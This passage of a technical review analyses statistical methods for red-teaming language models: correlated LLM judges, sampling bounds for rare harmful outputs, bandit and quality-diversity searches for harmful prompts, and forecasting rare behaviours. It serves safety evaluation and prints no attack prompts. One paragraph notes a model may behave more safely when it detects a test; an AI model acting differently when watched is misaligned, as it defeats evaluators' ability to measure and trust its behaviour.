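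| 16 | 15.8 | 9.1 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 91 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 5.0 |

The table assumes that each worker sends a prompt once. Sending it repeatedly has the same limit, because the same judge scores every repeat. At depth 5 of the dial example, the team makes about 21,000 queries per cell to bring its error down to 1/64. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, a correlation of $c = 0.001$ leaves a shared error of about 0.016, which is as large as 1/64. With $c = 0.2$, the shared error is about 0.22, and more queries don't reduce it.

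This shared error is the judge bias $b(x)$, which is fixed for any one prompt but varies across prompts, where it appears as a correlation between workers. The correlation formula measures how little an extra worker adds, and the $2B$ bound limits how far the returned prompt could fall short of the optimum.

Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to label 1,000 pairs of sentences, and checked the labels against the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas less than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was correct on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8%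 for the best single model.

Larger panels have the same problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 judges supplied only about two independent votes on similar tasks. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, 21 judges supplied about 2.6. Judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than writing new instructions for a model already on the panel.

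Correlations may differ in red-teaming, where the question is whether a response is harmful. A five-model majority vote in *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) agreed with human consensus on 92.2% of 500 responses to a safety benchmark, which is good evidence that panels work on typical responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found much weaker results on responses that an automated search had produced and a judge had flagged. Even near-unanimous judges were sometimes consistently wrong, and averaging their scores did not produce a clear match with human ratings.

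Choosing judges for their differences reduces the problem slightly, but far too little to make their errors independent. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models construct their answers to open-ended questions. Groups of five chosen for this diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

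Bandit algorithms for corrupted rewards treat a shared error as another corruption, with the drawback already described. Random human audits work better here as well. In tests of the audit method, raising the correlation between the judges' errors from about 0.16 to 0.82 did not invalidate its results. But the method requires that the human auditors not share the judges' blind spots, and a team can't check this by adding more automated judges.

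### Rare harms

A model that produces a harmful response once in 10,000 tries may look safe in a short test. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always generated the most likely next word. But 74.0% of the requests produced at least one response that the judge labeled harmful when the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each.

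The second figure may be too high, because a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of perfectly safe requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used the same judge to select responses for human labelling, and people rated many of them harmless.

P5 holds for rare harms as well as for common ones. The difficulty is that Hoeffding's inequality, which sets the number of repeats in Chen and colleagues' algorithm, is very wasteful when probabilities are small. Estimating a probability to within 0.0001 with 95% confidence takes

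$$\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.0001^2} \approx 184 \text{ million}$$

samples. The inequality has to cover the noisiest possible case, a coin that lands on 1 half the time and has a variance of 0.25. A coin that lands on 1 once in 10,000 flips has a variance of about 0.0001, which is 2,500 times smaller. Bernstein's inequality, another standard result, takes the variance into account, and it reduces the requirement to about 100,000 samples if the true rate is 0.0001 or less.

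Ruling out a rate takes fewer samples still. If the true rate were 0.0001, the chance of seeing no harmful response in $n$ samples would be $0.9999^n$, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 samples. A clean run of that length rules out a rate of 0.0001 or more with 95% confidence. More generally, $n$ clean samples rule out a rate above about $3/n$ with the same confidence, which is known as the "rule of three". *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) explains that the usual normal approximation fails here. After zero harmful responses, the approximation gives an estimate of zero with a margin of error of zero.

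Less extreme rates take few samples to test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean samples are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that a rate has improved takes more samples. By Kaur's formula, a team needs about 46,000 clean samples before the result is ten times as likely under a rate of 0.00005 as under a rate of 0.0001.

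Workers can divide the sampling of a single prompt perfectly. A hundred workers could collect 30,000 samples by making 300 queries each and sharing their results once. But a search covers many prompts. To rule out a rate of 0.0001 for all of 1,000 prompts at once, the team would need about 99,000 clean samples of each, or 99 million in total.

The judge must also be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, 30,000 samples of a perfectly safe prompt will produce about 300 flags that people will have to read. *Escaping Alignment* shows that if the judge flags a fraction $\epsilon$ of safe responses and the true rate of harm is $p$, the measured rate is $\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)p$, which can never fall below $\epsilon$. Missed harms also weaken a clean result. If the judge catches only 17.4% of harmful responses, as Qwen2.5-7B did in Gao's test, 30,000 samples without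 a flag rule out only rates above about 0.0006.

Bandit theory has a useful fix for the wasted samples. *Optimum-statistical Collaboration Towards General and Efficient Black-box Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces VHCT, a version of the HCT algorithm that adapts to the variance of the scores. A team could similarly change the level-by-level search to estimate each cell's variance before deciding how many times to repeat its evaluation. This would require only one extra exchange of results at each level and could save most of the queries.

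Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples in a different way, by altering the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common. They then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. An outside red team usually cannot use this method because it requires access to the model's internals.

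The weights can also be much larger than 1, which breaks P5's limit on the scores. Bandit methods for heavy-tailed rewards, in which rare values can be extremely large, might help. *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* includes a version that needs only a limit on the average cube of the reward's size. Its regret bound is much weaker, so the number of queries needed to guarantee a given average regret is roughly cubed. With $d = 0$, an average regret of 0.1 would take on the order of a million queries instead of a hundred.

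For ordinary yes/no scores, methods for heavy-tailed noise are unnecessary and can do harm. *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) describes the "median of means", which divides the scores into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. If a prompt produces a harmful response once in 1,000 tries and each block has 100 scores, about 90% of the blocks will contain no harmful response, so the median will be zero and the worker will label the prompt safe.

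### A target that changes

The model may change during a long search. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded proprietary models partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice. If a prompt has a harm score of 0.8 before an update and 0.1 after it, and the workers send half of their queries before the update and half after, their shared average will be 0.45, which is wrong for both versions.

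Chen and colleagues' search is particularly vulnerable to model updates because it drops cells permanently. If an update creates a weakness in a cell the workers have already dropped, they will never search there again. HOO keeps every cell and can eventually return to it, but its averages still include scores from the old version.

*Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* (Nguyen, Gaucher and Vernade, 2025) gives an algorithm for this problem when the options lie on a line, like the dial. The worker drops poor regions as usual but occasionally starts a "replay", which reopens every region at a coarser scale. For example, a replay at depth 3 spreads 512 queries over eight regions. If every region has looked poor at some point since the last restart, the worker concludes that the function has changed and restarts.

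The worker does not need to know in advance how often the function will change. Over $T$ queries, the average regret per query, measured against the best option at each moment, scales as $(L/T)^{1/3}$, ignoring logarithms, where $L$ is the number of periods between significant changes. With eight periods instead of one, the average regret doubles for the same number of queries. Keeping it the same requires eight times as many queries, about as many as eight separate searches would take. A change that raises or lowers every score equally does not count as significant, because the best option remains the same.

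A red team's simplest protection is to record the model version with every score and restart the search after an update. If the provider does not announce updates, the team can regularly resend a few prompts whose scores it knows. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 new queries are enough to estimate a prompt's current score to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. These checks will detect a large change in those prompts' scores but may miss a new weakness to other prompts.

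Targets that react to testing are harder to deal with, because Nguyen and colleagues assume that the target's changes do not depend on what the worker does. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also reports that submitting harmful queries often led to account suspensions. A search that repeats a prompt thousands of times, as Chen and colleagues' algorithm does, is easy for a provider to notice, and if the provider responds, later scores depend on earlier queries. The algorithms for corrupted rewards can tolerate a few such reactions, but if the target reacts throughout the search, the corruption grows in proportion to the number of queries and the algorithms' guarantee fails.

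Developers can prevent most of these changes by giving the workers a frozen copy of the model and turning off account-level defences. These steps do not help if the model behaves more safely when it detects a test, which Kaur warns is possible. Every worker would then measure the same unusually cautious behaviour, so their harm scores would agree closely but be too low.

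## What the search is meant to establish

If the workers solve these problems with noise, so that every average they compute is close to the true harm score, they can look for the prompt with the highest mean harm, which is the goal under P1. A red team might instead want the single most harmful response the target can give, an example of every kind of failure, or assurance that nothing is worse than what it has found.

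Three prompts show how much the choice matters. The judge gives a harmless response 0, mild harm 0.4 and catastrophic harm 1.

| Prompt | Responses | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mild harm half the time | 0.20 |
| B | Catastrophic harm once in 10,000 times | 0.0001 |
| C | A new kind of mild harm 45% of the time | 0.18 |

A team that wants the highest mean selects A, and one that wants the most harmful response selects B. A team collecting different kinds of failure wants all three. A team that wants assurance needs an upper limit on the harm from prompts it has never tried, so no list of prompts is enough.

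### The highest mean harm

A's mean is 2,000 times B's. With the constants from the dial example, Chen and colleagues' algorithm would drop a cell represented by B no later than depth 4.

Choosing A is right if harms add up and the scores are proportional to the damage. If users sent each prompt a million times, A would cause about 500,000 mild harms and B about 100 catastrophes. B does more damage only if one catastrophe is worse than 5,000 mild harms, but the judge scores a catastrophe only 2.5 times as high as a mild harm.

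The team could change the scale so that mild harm scores 0.0001. B's mean would then be 0.0001 and A's 0.00005, and a search for the highest mean would select B. But to tell the two prompts apart, the workers would have to estimate each mean to within about 0.000025, which takes nearly 3 billion queries per prompt by Hoeffding's inequality. A bound that uses the low variance of B's scores reduces the number for B to about 1.3 million. P1 can therefore accommodate rare catastrophes in principle, but few teams could run enough queries to do this for more than a handful of prompts.

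### The most harmful response

In *Extreme bandits*, Carpentier and Valko (2014) study a searcher who is judged only by the largest reward found. They call the problem "poles apart from classical bandits" because a source that occasionally gives a very large reward can have a low average. Their measure, extreme regret, compares the searcher's expected largest reward with what the searcher would have found by sampling only the best source.

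Their algorithm, ExtremeHunter, assumes that large rewards follow a power law. The probability that a source pays more than $x$ is roughly $Cx^{-\alpha}$ for large $x$, and a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. If $\alpha > 1$, the expected largest of $n$ rewards is approximately

$$(Cn)^{1/\alpha}\,\Gamma\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. ExtremeHunter samples every source a number of times, estimates $C$ and $\alpha$ for each, and then repeatedly samples the source whose largest reward could plausibly be highest. It is optimistic in the same way as HOO, but about the maximum instead of the mean.

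One of their experiments had three sources. The last column here comes from the formula.

| Source | Mean reward | Expected largest of 10,000 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with $\alpha = 1.5$ | 3.0 | 1,240 |
| Power law with $\alpha = 3$ | 1.5 | 29 |
| Nothing 80% of the time, otherwise power law with $\alpha = 1.1$ | 2.2 | 10,500 |

A standard bandit rule, UCB, eventually concentrated on the first source, which had the highest mean. ExtremeHunter did better by favouring the third source. It also beat UCB at finding the largest bursts of network traffic among five laptops. When the source with the heaviest tail also had the highest mean, UCB did well and found that source sooner than ExtremeHunter.

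Harm scores between 0 and 1 can't follow a power law, since no response scores above 1. The team could measure severity on an open-ended scale, such as the money an attack would cost, but this would break P5. Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2015), in *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits*, point out that extreme regret is too easy to satisfy when scores are bounded, because any searcher who keeps sampling every source will eventually get close to the highest possible reward, however inefficiently.

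They therefore measure how many times longer a searcher must search to match someone who samples only the best source. For any strategy, they construct $K$ sources for which this ratio keeps returning to about $K$ or more as the search gets longer. Sampling all $K$ sources in turn never takes more than $K$ times as long, so no strategy can guarantee a better ratio than this in the long run. The construction randomly assigns a series of increasingly good and rare outcomes to the sources, so finding one gives no clue to which source holds the next.

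The best source also depends on the number of queries. A almost certainly produces its worst response, which scores 0.4, within a handful of queries. B's expected maximum passes 0.4 only after about 5,100 queries, so A is better for shorter searches and B for longer ones. Using both can be better still. With 5,000 queries, the expected maximum is 0.40 from A alone and 0.39 from B alone, but 0.64 if the team sends A ten times and B 4,990 times.

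QoMax, a later method from *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022), makes weaker assumptions about the tail. It divides a source's rewards into blocks, takes the largest in each block, and compares sources by a quantile of these maxima, such as the median. Like the median of means, it can miss rare harm if the blocks are too small. B would need blocks of about 7,000 responses each before half the blocks contained a catastrophe.

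Until B produces its first catastrophe, it looks exactly like a harmless prompt, so its scores give the team no reason to prefer it. As with the isolated harmful prompt, workers can speed up the search by dividing a list of candidates among themselves, but the covering tree doesn't help.

### Every kind of failure

C scores only 0.02 below A, but an optimistic search is designed to discard it. If A is the worst prompt, Chen and colleagues' proof shows that their algorithm never splits a cell whose representative scores more than $6\nu_1\rho^h$ below A. With the dial's constants, this limit is 0.023 at depth 7 and 0.012 at depth 8, so the search drops any cell represented by C after depth 8. A shorter search might still be testing C when it stopped, but the team would return only the prompt with the highest estimate.

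Discarding C is correct under P1, since C can't be the worst prompt. But it is a serious mistake if the developers plan to fix A, because C might exploit a different weakness and still work after the fix. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a search guided by a single harm score can repeatedly select the same effective family of attacks.

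Quality-diversity search aims for a varied set of strong results. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Munshi and colleagues used for their maps of three models. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, call this kind of search "illumination" to distinguish it from optimisation.

MAP-Elites keeps the best prompt in each cell, so it compares C only with other prompts in C's cell. If the descriptor separates the two kinds of harm, MAP-Elites keeps C despite A's higher score. If the descriptor measures only style, and A and C share a style, A replaces C.

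Novelty search, another approach, ignores the score and favours whatever differs most from earlier results. Mouret and Clune report that it can beat a score-driven search when the route to the best result passes through poor ones, but works badly when there are very many possible behaviours.

Mouret and Clune created a parallel version of MAP-Elites that sends batches of candidates to networked computers. Sharing results helps workers for a different reason than in bandit theory, because altering a prompt from one cell may produce the best prompt yet for a distant cell. Workers therefore benefit from using one another's results as starting points. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together gave better results in each cell than searching them separately. But they don't prove that $m$ workers are $m$ times faster, and they warn that the search may leave cells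 empty even when suitable solutions exist.

A team that wanted to keep Chen and colleagues' guarantee could run one tree search for each kind of harm, comparing cells only within that kind. This is a good compromise when the kinds of harm are already known. Each search would have the usual speed-up, although ten kinds of harm could require ten times as many queries. Separate searches would not help with C, because nobody would have started a search for a kind of harm they didn't know existed.

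A well-filled grid can also be falsely reassuring. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, used MAP-Elites to look for weaknesses in models that score the steps of a mathematical argument. They also ran it on an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities. At each stage, they "repaired" every cell the search had reached by setting its severity to nearly zero, then checked the worst remaining cell.

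| Share of cells repaired | Worst severity remaining |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

Shihab and Afrin prove that the share of repaired cells can bound the average severity and the number of bad cells, but not the severity of the worst cell. Even in a real cell, finding and fixing one bad prompt doesn't show that the rest of the cell is safe.

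### An upper limit on harm

An optimistic search does produce an upper limit on $f^*$. When Chen and colleagues' workers finish depth $h$, their list still includes the cell that contains the worst prompt. Let $x_h$ be its representative, $\hat\mu(x_h)$ the team's estimate for that representative, and $\hat\mu_h^*$ the highest estimate at that depth. Then

$$f^* \leq f(x_h) + \nu_1\rho^h \leq \hat\mu(x_h) + 2\nu_1\rho^h \leq \hat\mu_h^* + 2\nu_1\rho^h$$

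The first step is P3, the second allows for the error in the estimate, and the third holds because no estimate exceeds the highest one. The workers don't need to know which cell contains the worst prompt. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the limit is valid at every finished depth.

With the dial's constants, $2\nu_1\rho^h$ is 0.031 at depth 5. If the highest estimate is 0.20, the team can conclude that no prompt in its search space has a harm score above 0.231.

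A worker running HOO can take the root's B-value as a similar limit. After $n$ queries, this B-value falls below $f^*$ with probability at most $n^{-2}$, by the inequality given earlier for U-values.

The limit applies to mean harm, so it does not rule out B. A prompt with a harm score of 0.231 could cause a catastrophe in 23% of its responses. To rule out prompts like B, the team would need a separate search with a judge that ignored mild harm and scored only catastrophes, and that search's limit would have to fall below 0.0001.

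Proving a low upper limit on the score can take far more queries than finding a bad prompt. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) compares the two tasks for exact scores and a known Lipschitz constant $L$, with a view to safety-critical uses such as certifying the highest nuclear hazard a system could reach. If $f$ is constant, the first query finds a maximum, but certifying that nothing scores more than $\varepsilon$ higher takes about $(L/\varepsilon)^D$ queries in $D$ dimensions, because the worker has to check the whole space for higher scores. With $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 100 queries in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten.

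For other functions, the number of queries needed is nearly proportional to

$$\int_X \frac{dx}{(f^* - f(x) + \varepsilon)^D}$$

Regions scoring far below the maximum add little to this total. With $D = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a region that ties with the maximum adds about ten million times as much as an equally large region scoring 0.4 below it. A model that is equally safe everywhere is therefore the hardest to certify to a given accuracy. A developer who accepts a looser limit needs far fewer queries. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the ten-dimensional flat case takes about 1,000.

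No certified algorithm can do much better, even one designed with knowledge of $f$, because the worker still has to rule out every other function that matches the scores so far. Bachoc and colleagues prove this by adding a bump to $f$, or subtracting one, in a region the worker has not visited. The worker gets the same scores in every case, so it makes the same queries and returns the same answer, and its certificate has to be large enough to cover all of these functions.

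Their bumps are small enough to respect $L$. If the team's constants are wrong, the hidden part can be much worse. Suppose every setting on the dial scores 0.20. After depth 5, the team has tested settings 1/64 apart and calculated its limit of 0.231. Suppose a second function is identical except for a narrow spike to 0.90 midway between two tested settings. With the same random draws, searching either function produces the same record. The limit is correct for the first function but 0.67 too low for the second.

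The spike has a slope of about 90, but the team assumed a slope of 1. Constants that allowed for the steeper slope would have raised the limit at depth 5 to about 3, which is useless because scores can't exceed 1. The search never tested the spike, so its results can't show which constants are right. A claim like "no prompt scores above 0.23" therefore depends on the team's evidence for the constants, and that evidence is weak for prompts.

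Shihab and Afrin reach a similar result for tested examples. If every tested example has a severity of at most $\varepsilon$ and every possible attack is within distance $r$ of a tested one, no attack can be more severe than $\varepsilon + Lr$. The distance has to reflect everything that affects severity, so two attacks in the same grid cell can still be far apart.

Random sampling offers some assurance without assuming that scores are smooth. Nishihara and colleagues describe a "rule of 59", under which the best of 59 random samples is in the top 5% with probability 0.95. If the scores are accurate, a team that drew 59 prompts at random and found none above 0.20 could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the prompts from that source score no higher, though the other 5% could have any score.

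### Forecasting from a sample of prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, go further by extrapolating to those few prompts. They measure the probability, however small, that each test prompt produces a particular harmful behaviour, and study how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. Developers can therefore use a test set to estimate the risk of failures that didn't occur in testing.

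Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a set of test prompts at random and estimate the probability $p$ of the behaviour for each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating $\psi$ to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in $n$ would exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

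The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many kinds of random quantity, the largest value in a long series approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, for which this line is nearly straight at high scores. In terms of the original probabilities, this means that $-\ln p$ for the worst of $n$ prompts shrinks as a power of $n$.

Suppose the line shows that one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least one in a million, and that one in 1,000 is as bad as B. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, and each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by 2/3 again.

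| Number of prompts | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 |

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, up to nearly three orders of magnitude more. They usually measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate without sampling.

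The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the data. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Low forecasts matter because they give false reassurance. The forecasts are rough, but a developer could still use them to tell a risk of one in a billion from one in a thousand.

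Two smaller tests were closer to red-teaming. When the team estimated probabilities by repeated sampling, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed one half. The team also used forecasts to decide whether to spend a budget on more prompts from a cheap attacking model or fewer from an expensive one. This led to the right choice in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecast-based choice was right in 79% of cases.

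All of this assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues make the same assumption when they predict the worst of a set of unseen requests. In their test, they used 30% of 7,725 prompts (309 requests in 25 wordings each) to predict the rest. If they divided the prompts at random, nearly every unseen prompt had a paraphrase among the measured ones, which makes their accurate predictions less surprising. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists the need for an explicit and reproducible distribution of prompts as one of the main challenges in estimating rare behaviour.

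Even a test set drawn from the right distribution can give a misleading forecast. If C's kind of prompt makes up one in 100,000, a test set of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing it, but a million prompts from users would include about ten. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can then be much too low, because the line describes only the kinds of prompt in the test set. The forecast can also be too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line.

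They tested the forecast on real user prompts flagged as toxic, using the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. These results are stronger evidence about practical use than Jones and colleagues' main tests, in which one model wrote all the prompts from the same instructions. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the target so that its worst cases become easier to forecast, which an outside red team can't do.

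### Why the forecast does not cover an adaptive attacker

An attacker who learns from each response can find prompts that sampling from a fixed distribution would almost never produce. Suppose the worst prompts make up one in a trillion of those a generator produces. A million independent draws have about a one-in-a-million chance of including any of them. But suppose these prompts lie inside twelve nested regions, each containing a tenth of the prompts in the region around it, and the harm score rises a little from each region to the next. Ignoring noise, an attacker who varies a prompt until its score rises, and then varies the improved version, needs about ten tries per region, or about 120 queries in total, compared with about a trillion for random sampling.

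The forecast depends on the number of prompts, but 120 prompts from this attacker are not comparable to 120 random ones. Jones and colleagues describe the attackers in their misuse tests as "non-adaptive" and leave the effect of adaptation to later work. Optimistic tree search and MAP-Elites are both adaptive, so a forecast from random prompts does not set an upper limit even on what the red team's own search might find.

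The team also cannot fit the line to the prompts its search produced. Step 3 uses a prompt's rank to estimate how rare it is, but the ten highest scores from a search may all come from variations on one successful prompt, so their ranks cannot be used to estimate how common such prompts are.

The team could get around this by treating a whole attack as a single draw. It could run 1,000 independent attacks of 500 queries each, record the highest probability each one reached, and use those values to forecast the highest probability that 100,000 such attacks would reach. The forecast would account for adaptation within an attack, but it would apply only to attackers who use the same methods and budget and do not learn from one another. The workers would also have to stop sharing results, because the forecast requires independent attacks.

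## The closest working cases

Engineers who test driving and flight software also search for dangerous inputs, but these inputs are mostly numbers, such as speeds and distances. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often the system fails. Tree search is an established tool in this field. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) applies it to driving and cites an earlier use on aircraft collision avoidance.

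The closest match to the theory is HooVer, a tool that Musavi, Sun and colleagues (2019) describe in *Verification and Parameter Synthesis for Stochastic Systems using Optimistic Optimization*. It runs a version of HOO on simulated traffic to find the starting conditions with the highest probability of a collision.

### HooVer

The user supplies a simulator, a range for each uncertain starting condition, and a test for unsafe states. HooVer picks a starting point $x$, runs the simulation for a fixed number of steps, and records 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The probability of a collision from $x$ therefore corresponds to the harm score with a yes/no judge.

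Musavi and colleagues built four kinds of traffic model: cars in a single lane, cars in several lanes, a car merging from a ramp, and a car approaching a pedestrian whom its sensor may fail to detect. The uncertainty has up to eight dimensions and comes from errors in measured positions and speeds.

HooVer's algorithm, HOO-MB, goes down the tree as HOO does but simulates each chosen starting point $b$ times instead of once. After $k$ batches in total, a cell at depth $h$ that has received $t$ of them has the U-value

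$$U = \hat\mu + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln k}{bt}} + \nu\rho^h$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise. For yes/no outcomes $\sigma = 1/2$ is valid, which makes the allowance for noise less than half of HOO's for the same number of queries.

Batching saves computation because basic HOO recalculates the whole tree after every query. With batches of $b$, the tree has $1/b$ as many cells and HooVer updates it $1/b$ as often, so recalculation takes less work by a factor of about $b^2$. But HooVer also tries fewer different starting points. Musavi and colleagues tested this trade-off on the single-lane model with 800,000 queries, averaging ten runs for each batch size.

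| Batch size | Cells in the tree | Running time (seconds) | Collision probability found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75,996 | 2,568 | 0.975 |
| 100 | 7,596 | 506 | 0.976 |
| 400 | 1,900 | 512 | 0.974 |
| 1,600 | 468 | 573 | 0.967 |
| 6,400 | 116 | 678 | 0.894 |

Their bound on the loss after $N$ queries is, ignoring constants,

$$\left(\frac{\ln(N/b) + b}{N}\right)^{1/(d+2)}$$

When $d = 0$, this is more than four times as large for batches of 400 as for batches of 10, but the result hardly changed. Batches of 6,400 left too few cells to search with.

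The cell counts are totals over four trees because HooVer, like POO, runs copies of the search with different values of $\rho$. Each of the four copies gets a quarter of the budget, and HooVer then simulates each copy's answer many more times to choose the best. The counts imply that this final test took about 10,000 simulations per copy, or 5% of the budget, which is enough to estimate a probability to within 0.014 with 95% confidence.

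The four copies never share results, so they are not cooperating workers in the sense of P6. But batching would make cooperation easy, because the simulations in a batch don't depend on one another. With 400 workers, a batch of 400 would take one step, and 1,600 workers could serve all four trees and finish the 800,000 queries in 500 steps. The workers would have to share results after nearly every step, which is feasible for programs but not for people. Musavi and colleagues did not try this, but their table suggests that it would barely reduce quality.

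HooVer's results also changed little when the guess about smoothness was poor. With $\nu = 1$, it found a collision probability of 0.964 when the largest $\rho$ was 0.95, and between 0.972 and 0.976 for values from 0.8 down to 0.01. Musavi and colleagues suggest a small value when the smoothness is unknown. This may work well in practice, but it loses the guarantee. At $\rho = 0.01$ the allowance for smoothness almost vanishes after the first level, so the search has the same weakness as UCT.

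The proof also has a gap. It treats HooVer's answer as the best point sampled, but that point can't be identified when outcomes are noisy. HooVer instead returns the cell with the highest B-value at the tree's greatest depth. The bound does hold for a queried point chosen at random, as it does for HOO.

Nobody knew the true highest collision probability in the traffic models, so these experiments could not measure the loss. In a separate test with a known answer, HooVer tuned the four settings of a controller, and the distance from the best settings fell from 0.594 after 1,000 queries to 0.022 after 32,000.

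### The sharp-peak test

Musavi and colleagues compared HooVer with PlasmaLab, an established tool that divides a simulation budget among candidate choices. They wrote a plug-in so that both tools used the same simulator. HooVer was inaccurate at small budgets, before its tree had reached a useful depth, but became more accurate than PlasmaLab as the budget grew.

To see why, they replaced the traffic with a formula for the collision probability on a square with sides of length 1:

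$$f = 0.3\,e^{-r^2/s}$$

Here $r$ is the distance from the centre of the square, and a smaller $s$ makes the peak narrower. With $s = 0.1$, more than a fifth of the square has at least half the maximum probability, and both tools did well. With $s = 0.0003$, only about 1/1,500 of the square does. PlasmaLab was still ahead at small budgets, but HooVer needed far fewer queries to get close to the maximum. HooVer took the lead at larger budgets as the peak narrowed.

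The collision probability is below one in 10,000 at points more than 0.05 from the centre of the sharpest peak. HooVer therefore has to find the peak by spreading its queries before the slope can guide it, which explains the slow start. The theory can still cover this peak, because P3 holds with $\nu = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$ if the tree halves the two sides in turn.

This is encouraging for a red team that expects narrow weaknesses and can run a long search. But the peak sat at the exact centre of the square, where a halving tree makes its first cuts, so a peak at a random position would have been a fairer test.

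### Why traffic fits the premises better

| Premise | Starting conditions in HooVer | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| P1: highest mean | The user wants the start with the highest collision probability | A red team may prefer the most severe response or many kinds of failure |
| P2: covering tree | HooVer can halve any range and simulate any point in it | Text needs a descriptor, and some cells may have no usable prompt |
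| P3: smoothness | A small change in position usually changes the risk a little | A small change in wording can turn a refusal into an answer |
| P4: few near-worst regions | Unknown | Unknown |
| P5: well-behaved noise | The simulator records collisions directly and does not change | Judges make mistakes, and the target may change |
| P6: interchangeable, sharing workers | Copies of the simulator are identical, but the four searches do not share | Different attacking models may write different prompts for the same cell |

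The largest advantage is in P3, and it comes partly from the randomness in how the simulated cars move. If the probabilities of their next positions change continuously with their current positions, the probability of a collision also changes continuously with the starting state. Continuity does not guarantee useful constants, as the example of $1/\ln x$ showed, but engineers at least have a physical reason to expect smoothness, while a red team has only its measurements.

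Even here, the experiments go well beyond the theory's guarantees. In the dial example, at most seven cells per level could remain candidates. For a similar peak in eight dimensions, the limit is $7^8$, or about 5.8 million cells, which is about seven times the 800,000 queries in the batching test. HooVer's good results in high dimensions are evidence about these traffic models, but a user could not have predicted them from the bound. The results apply only to the simulator, which may differ from real traffic.

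More recent driving tests have used even smaller spaces. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) searched over three parameters (the car's speed, an obstacle's speed and the distance between them) and then over six. One version of the search settled around one of the two kinds of dangerous situation, while another kept exploring until it had found both. Even a search of a small, well-measured space therefore needs to be checked for what it missed.

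### Bandit methods on language models

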